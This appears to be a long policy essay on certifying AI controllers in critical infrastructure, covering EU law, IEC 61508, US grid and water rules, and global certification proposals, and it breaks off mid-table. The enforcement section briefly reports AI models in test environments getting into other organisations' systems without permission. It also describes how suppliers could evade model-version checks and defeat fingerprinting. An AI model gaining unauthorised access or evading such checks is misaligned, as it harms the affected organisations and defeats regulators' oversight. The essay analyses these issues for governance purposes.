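The Act's requirements depend on whether the AI counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure may endanger them. AI used only for the non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

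A waterworks might use one neural network to set the dose of chlorine that kills germs and another to schedule the pumps to run when electricity is cheap. Under the amended wording, the first looks like a safety component and the second like optimisation. But the pump scheduler can also affect safety, because if it stops too many pumps, the pressure in the mains will fall and dirty groundwater can leak in.

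Other texts suggest a narrower reading. The original Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as "not necessary in order for the system to function", so an AI that doses chlorine may not qualify, because a waterworks can hardly function without dosing. The European Commission issued draft guidelines in May 2026, before the amendments became law. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the guidelines require a component to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly and exclude systems that only inform, optimise or provide cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result a "narrow gateway". The Commission's example of a system that qualifies is an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

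So an AI that monitors a plant may be high-risk while the AI that runs the plant is not, which a safety engineer would consider backwards. The new wording about failure seems to prevent this, because an article of a law outweighs its preamble or a draft guideline. The final guidelines should make this clear, because otherwise suppliers have an obvious reason to describe their controllers as efficiency tools.

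#### Duties, and who checks them

A supplier of high-risk AI must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document the design, and build the system to keep logs. People must be able to oversee the AI, and it must be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The Act does not set an acceptable failure rate. The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it in use. If the AI causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the supplier must normally report it within two days of finding out.

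For infrastructure, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own quality-management system, its own technical file, and whether its development process matches the file. Then it signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. The 2026 amendments list the systems that outside assessors can be approved to examine. The only high-risk uses included from the Act's main list are biometric systems, such as AI that recognises emotions from faces, so AI that protects a city's gas supply will not get an outside assessment.

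One practical argument for self-assessment is that Europe has few assessors who understand both neural networks and gas pipelines, and a superficial outside check could give false confidence. Authorities can also inspect the file later and fine a supplier up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (smaller companies have lower limits). But a supplier that has misunderstood how its network behaves will probably repeat the mistake in its assessment.

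#### Dates and standards

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A supplier that has sold or installed at least one unit of a model before the deadline can also keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A water company could buy a dosing controller in 2035 that had never gone through the assessment, if the first unit entered service in November 2027. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendments don't settle whether retraining a network counts as a significant change in its design.

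Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out that month and the rest were still in development. Suppliers therefore still have no harmonised standard for how accurate or robust a controller has to be.

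### IEC 61508 and its integrity levels

Engineers in many industries already use IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment that covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Some industries, such as chemicals, have their own versions. Each of the standard's safety integrity levels (SILs) sets a target for how often a safety function may fail.

| Level | Function that rarely has to act: failures per demand | Function that acts often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
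|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

As in aviation, the level also determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software.

Suppose the waterworks' conventional controller would overdose the water with chlorine once in five years, and the company will tolerate a dangerous overdose reaching customers once in 20,000 years. A separate device that shuts off the chlorine must fail no more than once in 4,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. The company now installs a neural network and believes it will overdose the water only once in 25 years. The shut-off device could then fail once in 800 demands, and a cheaper SIL 2 device would be enough.

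The standard does not allow this saving. If a company does not treat its ordinary controller as safety equipment, it may not claim that the controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. At that rate, the shut-off device may fail at most once in about 1,750 demands, so it must still meet SIL 3. The controller must also be independent of the device, and the company needs data or analysis to support the rate it claims.

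This rule predates the current enthusiasm for neural networks, but it suits them well because the safety argument then rests on few assumptions about the controller.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has a table of software techniques that advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation at SIL 1. The entry covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, not learned controllers in general. A developer may still use a discouraged technique if they can justify it to the assessor, so the standard does not prohibit AI, although people sometimes say it does. In practice, the requirement that software be traceable and reviewable is a much bigger obstacle than this entry.

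#### Extending the standard to AI

ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject in 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It asks first what the AI does:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of the safety equipment in operation.
- **Level B:** engineers use the AI only while developing the equipment.
- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it, for example by causing more demands.
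- **Level D:** the AI is outside the safety function, and separation keeps it from having any effect.

It then sorts the technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure it. In class I, existing safety standards are enough. In class II they are not, but engineers can identify other methods that cover what the standards miss. In class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

The dosing and feedwater networks are both at level C because their mistakes create demands on a protection device. A small network with a proof of its important properties might reach class II. A general-purpose language model in the same job would be hard to place anywhere but class III. This is a better way to sort AI than ranking it by autonomy, because it accounts for both the function and the available evidence.

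However, a technical report contains only information, not requirements, so no company can comply with it. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to supply the requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples.

### American grids: binding rules that don't mention AI

The 2003 blackout led Congress to create compulsory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Penalties can exceed $1.5 million a day for each violation. The standards appear to contain no requirements specifically for AI, but several would restrict it.

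The grid standard PER-003 requires the organisations that run the grid to staff their control rooms with certified human operators. An AI may advise these operators or even act for them, but it can't hold the certificate. Another standard, PRC-005, sets how often protective equipment must be tested. The security standards govern who can access important computers and how the software on them is changed.

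The rule most relevant to a learned system is PRC-023, which covers the kind of relay that disconnected the Ohio line in 2003. Generally, a relay must not disconnect a line because of heavy load until the load exceeds 150% of the line's rating. The requirement is the same for an electromechanical relay and a neural network, and it is precise enough for engineers to prove that a small network meets it. Few rules in this field are this precise, and most of what a grid controller should do is harder to state in one sentence.

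A grid operator does not need federal approval before using new control software. Auditors check compliance afterwards, typically every three years for the organisations with the most responsibility. Local distribution networks mostly fall under state regulators instead.

### American waterworks: rules about the water

Federal law regulates the water leaving a treatment plant much more closely than the systems that control the plant. Plants that treat river or lake water must not let the disinfectant in the water they send out stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. Larger plants must measure it continuously. Violations can cost about $70,000 a day.

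These limits would catch a network that persistently added too little chlorine. They are less likely to catch a brief overdose, because the federal maximum of 4 milligrams per litre applies to an annual average. If a controller kept the level at 1 milligram per litre all year except for one day at 20, the annual average would be only 1.05, well within the limit. People would notice the overdose, and other rules might apply.

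States certify the people who operate waterworks, and they review the design of new or substantially modified plants. A software change might not count as a substantial modification. Waterworks that store large amounts of chlorine gas must also follow chemical-safety rules, and some must analyse the effects of a change before making it.

Federal law also requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their automated systems. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done the assessment, but they don't submit it. In March 2023, the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction in October after three states and two water associations challenged it in court. A rule on AI could face the same objections about cost and legal authority.

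### What is only advice

Most American documents that mention AI in infrastructure are voluntary, including two from federal agencies. In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a framework that divides responsibilities among AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners in several other countries issued principles for AI in industrial control. The principles recommend that operators understand the AI, decide whether the job needs it, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely.

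Montana is an exception among the states. Under its Right to Compute Act of 2025, anyone who deploys a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of recognised frameworks, though nobody has to approve it.

### The same network under different rules

The same small neural network for controlling a valve would face very different checks across these industries. The table includes aircraft and medical devices for comparison.

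| Where | Who judges the system | When | Main evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Aviation authority | Before use | Safety assessment and development records; learning assurance for AI | No certificate; grounding |
| Medical devices (US) | FDA, for most devices that need review | Before sale | Usually comparison with an earlier device | Recall or seizure |
| Reactors (US) | NRC, or the operator if the change passes screening | Before use | Compliance with the regulations and the plant's safety analysis | Fines, orders, loss of licence |
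| Reactors (Britain) | The operator, with ONR's agreement for important changes | Before use | Safety case | Prosecution; order to stop |
| Infrastructure (EU) | The supplier | Before sale, from December 2027; authorities can check later | Technical file and quality-management system | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Equipment under IEC 61508 | An assessor, more independent at higher levels | Before use | Failure targets and development records | None, unless a law or contract requires compliance |
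| High-voltage grid (US) | Auditors | After use begins | Records of compliance with reliability standards | Over $1.5 million a day per violation |
| Drinking water (US) | Mostly state regulators | Plant design before use; water quality afterwards | Test results and certified operators | About $70,000 a day |

Checking afterwards is reasonable when failures are fairly frequent, small and easy to reverse. If 1,000 of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States used the same dosing network, and each had one minor failure in ten years, regulators would hear of about two failures a week, and the supplier could correct the fault. Regulators would learn much more from those reports than from a file written before the first installation.

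The high-voltage grid has no such supply of small failures. It has few control rooms, and one mistake can cut power to millions of people before an audit could find it. The case for approval in advance is therefore strongest for the grid, where control software now needs none. Copying aviation's whole process would be slow and might keep out tools that prevent blackouts. A more modest rule would let a learned system control grid equipment only after the operator shows that independent protection limits the damage from any command the system could give. Grid engineers would find that hard to show, because disconnecting equipment can itself spread a blackout, but they could start with systems that control a single substation.

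## What would a global certification body for AI do?

An airline, a water utility and a power company could all buy controllers built on the same foreign AI model. Each would answer to a different regulator, and an American grid operator could switch the controller on without anyone's approval. Researchers and governments have therefore proposed global bodies to certify or oversee AI, usually modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). However, national authorities, not ICAO or the IAEA, approve aircraft and license reactors.

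### What the aviation body does

ICAO's legal basis is the Convention on International Civil Aviation (FCDO, 1953), which 52 governments negotiated in Chicago in late 1944. Article 37 gives ICAO the job of adopting international standards on subjects such as airworthiness and crew licensing. Article 31 requires every aircraft on an international flight to have a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registered it. Article 33 requires other states to recognise that certificate if it was issued under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

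A state can depart from a standard it finds impracticable, but Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO, which tells the other members. The standards take effect through national rules, and ICAO describes interpreting and implementing them as a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of each state's authorities.

The Convention doesn't mention audits. ICAO began regular, mandatory audits of its members in January 1999 because of widespread concern about weak oversight, according to ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution*. The audits rest on resolutions of ICAO's Assembly, in which every member has a vote, and on a memorandum that each state signs. By January 2025, ICAO had covered 187 of its 193 members.

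ICAO auditors ask a standard set of questions about a state's laws, inspectors, licensing, accident investigation and so on. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. If 540 of 600 answers were satisfactory, the score would be 90%, even if most of the 60 failures concerned airworthiness. ICAO therefore also calculates a score for each area.

ICAO's auditors inspect states, not airlines or manufacturers. If they find that a state is letting an airline, for example, operate below the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and sends the details to all its members, who decide how to respond.

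### Accepting another country's certificate

Article 33 lets a foreign airliner land without a new inspection of its design. But before an airline can register a foreign-built model at home, its country's aviation authority normally has to approve the design too. To avoid repeating all the original work, authorities make agreements about how far to rely on each other.

The agreement between the United States and the European Union came into force in 2011. Each side accepts the other's findings and approvals on terms given in annexes, according to EASA's *Consolidated Version of the Agreement between the USA and the EU* (2025). They write an annex only when they agree that their rules and procedures are compatible enough. Each side may still set its own level of safety and act immediately against a danger. If talks fail to settle a dispute about certain findings, either side can stop accepting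 them after 30 days' notice, although earlier approvals remain valid.

EASA describes three ways for one aviation authority to handle another's approval. Some approvals are valid at once, with no further paperwork. For others, the receiving authority issues its own approval without a technical review. In the remaining cases, it reviews issues chosen by risk and relies on the original authority for the rest.

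A dispute between the United States and Canada showed how much the mutual acceptance of certifications depends on goodwill. On 29 January 2026, President Trump said Canada had wrongly refused to certify Gulfstream business jets, and threatened to decertify all Canadian-made aircraft and impose tariffs on them. American rules appear to let the FAA revoke certificates only for safety reasons. Bloomberg's *FAA Backs Trump's Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026) reported that the head of the FAA nonetheless said he expected other authorities to accept the FAA's certifications.

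Canada certified the last two of the four disputed models on 23 February, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). Narcity's *Canada just approved US-made jets under threat of massive new tariffs* noted that it did so despite concerns about de-icing, which had made the FAA's own certification conditional. The Canadian engineers may have been satisfied on the merits, but outsiders can't tell, and a certificate is weaker evidence of safety if a trade threat may have influenced it.

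Before authorities could accept each other's findings on learned controllers under an agreement of this kind, they would have to broadly agree on what counts as evidence. The FAA and EASA have yet to agree on a method for machine learning.

### The atomic agency's two jobs

The IAEA's legal basis is its Statute, which came into force in 1957. The agency's jobs include safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material meant for peaceful use does not go into weapons. Under the Statute, the agency can apply safeguards to a state's activities at that state's request, or to an arrangement between states at the request of the parties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises have no such duty.

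Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check a state's accounts of its nuclear material against measurements, seals and cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors must be able to detect the loss of that much. A state with a dangerous reactor can still pass this inspection, because the inspectors look for material diverted to weapons rather than bad engineering.

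The IAEA's other job is to write safety standards. It must apply them to its own operations and to projects that use materials or services it supplies. *IAEA Safety Standards*, a poster by Colgan, Delattre and Pinak, quotes the agency's Statute, under which the standards apply to a country's other nuclear activities only "at the request of a State". Many countries copy the standards into their own rules, but the agency doesn't license reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 adds binding duties, though the main check on compliance is that states review one another's reports every three years.

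For an AI controller in a power station, the IAEA's safety standards are a closer precedent than the safeguards inspectors that people usually have in mind when they call for an "IAEA for AI". Those standards are largely advisory.

### Certifying a product, a firm or a state

A global body could issue certificates for three different things. The table applies each to the neural network on the feedwater valve.

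| Object | Existing example | What the certificate would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | An aircraft's type certificate | This version of the network met stated requirements for this use | How a retrained version behaves |
| Firm | An ISO 9001 certificate for quality management | The supplier follows sound methods | Whether this network works |
| State's regulation | An ICAO audit, though ICAO gives scores instead of certificates | The national regulator has adequate laws, staff and inspections | Whether the regulator examined this network, and how well |

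Certifying products gives the most direct evidence but takes the most work. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices alone has 1,614 entries, and many will change after approval. ICAO, by contrast, averaged about 40 audits and related visits a year over 24 years, reaching its 1,000th in 2023. A global body could manage 40 a year with a modest staff.

A state's certificate also remains valid when a supplier retrains a model, because it covers the regulator rather than the model. But that makes it only indirect evidence that the model is safe. The FAA would probably have passed any audit of national regulators in 2017, the year it approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

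### The proposal for an International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for certifying states. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify "jurisdictions" (countries or other territories with their own laws). The proposal excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes and focuses on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety.

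To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it could enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards could require three kinds of licence:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence to train and release a model that takes more than about 10²⁴ calculations to train. It would tell the regulator in advance about the data, the training and the hardware. The developer or an outside party would then assess the model's dangers.
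- **Firms.** A company that trains such models would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres.** An operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for them, protect them against intruders, and refuse to rent them to unlicensed developers.

National regulators would oversee AI firms. A country that couldn't afford its own experts could ask the International AI Organization to monitor its firms, but the country would still impose any penalties. Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators partly because inspecting an advanced model can reveal how to build one, and the developer's home government won't want foreign inspectors to learn that.

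#### Trade rules

The organisation would have no power to punish anyone, so participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other inputs to those countries. These measures would give a country that wanted to sell AI products, or buy the chips to make them, a reason to seek certification.

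In the stronger version of the plan, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Normally each government hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this plan, punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would need more political will at the start and could fall apart if a few large markets left.

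Trager and colleagues argue that trade law would allow restrictions on uncertified AI. World trade agreements let countries restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A ban that follows an international standard is also easier to defend than one a country invents itself. The argument is weaker for goods that were made using uncertified AI but don't contain it. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions can "arguably" cover production methods as well as finished products.

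#### Starting without a treaty

The International AI Organization wouldn't need a treaty, because states wouldn't give it legal powers over them. It would only publish standards and say which countries met them, and each parliament would decide whether to attach consequences. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) lists not needing a treaty among the plan's advantages. Precedents include ICANN, the private non-profit body that manages internet domain names, and the International Organization for Standardization.

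In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could found the body and let its trade rules attract others. This would avoid years of negotiation, but the countries with the largest markets would still have to pass import laws, and they disagree about AI. The founders would also have to decide who governs the body. They could copy the IAEA, which reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

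In 2023, Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. More than three years later, no government appears to have adopted the plan.

### Other designs

In May 2023, the OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. This body could inspect systems, require audits and restrict releases. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, went further in November 2025 and proposed a treaty to limit large training runs and keep AI chips under supervision.

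The main argument for an agency with its own inspectors is that it wouldn't have to trust a government's account of its own companies. Trager and colleagues object that the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics can delay or block a response. The countries with the most advanced AI would also be the ones under inspection, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the nuclear-weapon states from mandatory inspections. AI is also harder to account for than plutonium because, although inspectors can count chips, a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

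Others would rather connect national regulators than put a new agency above them. Cameron Kerry and three co-authors argued for such a network in a February 2025 Brookings Institution paper. Government AI safety institutes have met as a network since November 2024 and have tested models together. The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators worked similarly when they wrote their joint principles for AI. Networks can start quickly and let members share what they learn, but members still make separate decisions, and countries with no capable regulator have little to contribute.

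Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, have argued since 2019 that governments should license private companies to regulate AI. A government would set the results these regulators had to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate. AI firms would have to hire one of the regulators and obey its rules. Shipping has long had a similar arrangement, with governments letting private classification societies survey ships on their behalf. Forestry has a version with less government involvement. More than forty organisations certify forests for the Forest Stewardship Council, and a separate body checks the certifiers.

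Private certifiers can pay engineers more than most governments do, and could work in many countries. But a certifier has a reason to be lenient if its clients choose and pay it. The government can withdraw its licence if results are poor, but where disasters are rare, a careless certifier could go decades without one.

Some governments prefer to rely on existing bodies. In a 2023 policy paper, Britain left domestic regulation of AI to each industry's regulators. The international equivalent would leave aircraft to ICAO, reactors to the IAEA, and industrial equipment to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC already runs schemes in which certifiers review one another's work and countries agree not to repeat the tests. These bodies understand the machinery, but they move slowly on AI. ICAO, for example, has scheduled a symposium on AI in aviation for 2027. Several bodies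 might also have to examine the same general-purpose model separately.

Bayer (2025) proposes a different design in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*. The European Union would lead a body of states, companies, researchers and civil society that dealt only with catastrophic risks. It would license the online interfaces (APIs) through which customers use high-risk models, and could give them their own internet domain, ".aiapi". A company that broke the rules would lose its place on the register. This scheme would need no inspectors, but Bayer acknowledges that it would miss models running in private, closed systems.

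### What the United Nations has set up

The United Nations has so far chosen study and discussion over certification. Its advisory body on AI considered an international agency in 2024 but did not recommend one at that stage. In August 2025, the General Assembly created two smaller institutions, both limited to non-military AI. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses existing research in annual reports, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other participants, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

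The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports on research but does not regulate. Trager and colleagues think such a panel would complement their plan because its findings could inform the standards. Neither panel can inspect a company, audit a regulator or issue a certificate.

Even this much was contentious. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. China is more willing to build institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate standards and share technology, especially with developing countries.

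The International AI Organization would need support from governments with large markets, so American opposition is a serious problem for it. That opposition matters less for agreements between regulators in a single industry, such as the one the FAA and EASA made in June 2026.

### Would these bodies cover a plant controller?

Most of these proposals are about frontier models, and their thresholds would exclude most plant controllers. Training a neural network takes roughly six calculations per weight for each example. Training the feedwater network, which has 4,609 weights, on a century of readings at one per second would take about 10¹⁴ calculations. The licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest is ten billion times higher. They note that their approach could apply more broadly, but a lower threshold wouldn't help much, because the danger from a valve controller depends on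 the valve it operates rather than the amount of computation used to train it.

A controller built on a general-purpose model is a better test. Suppose a foreign supplier adapts a large language model developed in its own country to run an electricity substation. The model reads alarms and operating procedures, then sends commands to the circuit breakers. The grid company that buys the system runs a frozen copy on its own computers, with no internet connection.

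Under Bayer's plan, the grid company would probably need no licence, because it doesn't use the model through an online interface. If it connected the substation to the developer's servers, the licensing rules would apply, but attackers would have another way in.

Under the plan for an International AI Organization, the supplier's national regulator would license the model and its developer. The organization would audit that regulator and certify the supplier's country, and the grid company's government would check the certificate before allowing the import. None of these steps would check whether the model might open the wrong breaker, because the licensing tests would concern dangers such as helping terrorists. Safety at the substation would depend on whatever rules the grid company's country had.

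If the supplier's country had no certificate, the import would be illegal, even if independent protection made every possible command harmless. The ban could also cover products that contain no AI, because Trager and colleagues want any AI involved in developing an imported product to come from a certified country. If a language model from an uncertified country had written the software in an ordinary relay, the rule could bar the relay. Customs officers would have no practical way to find out how the software was written.

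If grid regulators copied aviation instead, they would first agree on a standard for controllers that operate grid equipment. The authority in the supplier's country would examine the complete product: the frozen model, the commands it may send, and the separate equipment that blocks dangerous commands. It would certify that version. The grid company's own authority would accept most of these findings and review only what was different about the company's grid, such as whether losing this substation would overload the neighbouring lines.

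| | International AI Organization | Grid regulators on the aviation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| What receives the certificate | The supplier's country | One version of the controller |
| Who checks its effect on the substation | Nobody, unless national rules require it | Both countries' authorities |
| The supplier retrains the model | The country's certificate still holds | The new version needs approval |
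| The developer keeps its training data secret | Its own regulator may have seen the data | Assessors rely on tests and protective equipment |
| The model comes from an uncertified country | The import is illegal | The controller can still pass |

The aviation approach fits the substation better because somebody examines the substation itself. It would also take longer to set up, because no worldwide body for power grids has ICAO's role. NERC, the North American body, covers only the United States, Canada and part of Mexico. American regulators would also have to start requiring approval in advance.

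The two designs could work together. Because tests can miss a backdoor, a grid authority would need to know who trained the model and on what data. A certified regulator in the developer's country could confirm this without revealing the developer's secrets. This would help against a careless developer or a criminal who tampered with the training, but it would help little if the grid authority suspected the foreign government itself, because the regulator would be part of that government.

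## Who could enforce global certification rules?

Suppose the foreign supplier of the substation's language model gets a certificate for one frozen version, then installs a newer one without disclosing it. The circuit breakers, screens and paperwork would look the same. Enforcing the rules would require someone to notice the change and a government willing to punish the supplier.

### Noticing that software has changed

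Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some released up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although every model was certified. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by attaching instruments to cars and driving them. American regulators made the cheating public in September 2015, about seven years after the first sales.

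Inspectors of AI would also have to check systems in ordinary use. Hardware is the easiest thing to check. Large data centres show up in satellite images, and since 2025 the research group Epoch AI has used these images and building permits to estimate the centres' size. Trager and colleagues, who proposed the International AI Organization, suggest exploring a registry that would give each specialised chip an identity number and record its owner.

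Individual chips are harder to track than buildings. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a customer, Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had not known of the diversion, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips. A foreign inspector will struggle to track chips if even the manufacturer's own count is in dispute.

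A chip can help by reporting where it is. In 2025 Nvidia developed software that does this using the time a signal takes to travel. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply reaches a trusted server within ten milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. This helps check who could train or run a very large model, but the feedwater network would run on almost any cheap processor.

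An inspector checking a plant controller would start with the file that contains the model's weights. The installed file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents, would change completely if a single weight changed. The inspector could compare this hash with the one on the certificate in seconds. The check works only if the operator shows the inspector the file in use, which a dishonest operator might not do.

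If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the inspector sees only its answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 online services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Developers can also plant fingerprints, which are unusual questions that only their model will answer in a preset way. In 2025, Anshul Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in a small language model without noticeably harming it. Later that year, Nasery and another group defeated ten published fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Inspectors who rely on fingerprints will therefore catch careless suppliers more often than those determined to avoid detection.

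Logs allow a stronger check. If the operator records each input, each output and any random numbers the model used, an inspector can rerun some entries on the certified version and compare the outputs. Adam Karvonen and colleagues showed in November 2025 that about 300 words or word fragments of output are enough to detect, almost without error, that someone had replaced a language model with a heavily compressed copy. A small frozen network rerun on identical hardware should reproduce the logged outputs exactly.

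Suppose an operator used an unapproved version 1% of the time. An inspector who reran k randomly chosen log entries would catch at least one of the unapproved version's decisions with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ, provided the approved version disagreed with those decisions. With 300 entries, that probability is 95%. An operator could evade this check by leaving entries out of the log. A sealed recorder on the valve or breaker, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would show whether the log matched what the equipment did.

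Incident reports require the fewest resources and depend most on honesty. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models running in test environments got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI's most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times reported that staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that executives had not acted on them (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A regulator waiting for incident reports would not have seen those internal warnings.

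### What happens to a country that fails

ICAO's auditors found in January 2015 that Thailand had been giving airlines operating certificates without proper checks. Within weeks, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO published its safety concern in June. After Thailand created a new aviation authority and made its airlines qualify again, ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017.

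The United States runs its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities. If one falls below ICAO's standards, that country's airlines may keep their existing American routes but can't add new ones. India was under this restriction for 14 months from January 2014, Mexico for more than two years from May 2021, and Thailand from December 2015 until April 2025. The restriction doesn't require a crash first, and the airlines that lost business had a strong reason to press their governments to fix the aviation authorities.

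The Financial Action Task Force applies a similar method to money laundering. It has about 40 members, no treaty and no power to fine anyone. Assessors visit a country and rate its laws and how well it applies them. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list" while it fixes them, and the worst cases go on a blacklist, which in 2025 contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Much of the punishment comes from banks, which charge more or refuse business when a country is listed. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

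Countries usually respond by passing the laws that the task force asks for, which is easier than catching money launderers. The task force also puts powerful countries on its lists less often. In 2016, assessors rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but the task force never put it on either list.

The atomic agency has a worse record and has failed in two different ways. Before 1991, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared uranium in order, while Iraq secretly worked on enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors discovered the programme's scale only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them far wider access. In 1997, the agency introduced an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. More than 140 states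 have since brought it into force.

In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the International Atomic Energy Agency analyzed samples and detected that it had done so several times. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea then suspended its withdrawal and reached a deal with the United States. When that deal collapsed in 2002, it expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

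Like these bodies, an AI certifier would probably have more success with a careless country than a defiant one. Thailand wanted its airlines to fly abroad, so losing access to foreign airports hurt. North Korea had little trade to lose and wanted the bomb more than it wanted that trade. Most governments whose companies export valves and grid software are closer to Thailand.

### Why would a country join?

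A simple game with two countries shows the problem. Each can join a scheme and regulate its AI companies strictly, at a cost of 3 units. Strict regulation in one country prevents accidents in both, which is worth 2 units to each. If both join, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one joins, it gets 2 − 3 = −1, while the outsider gets 2.

With an import ban added, a country that stays outside while the other joins loses sales worth 4 units. The member loses 1 unit because it can't buy the outsider's products. The table shows one country's result.

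| The other country | Join, no ban | Stay outside, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay outside, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
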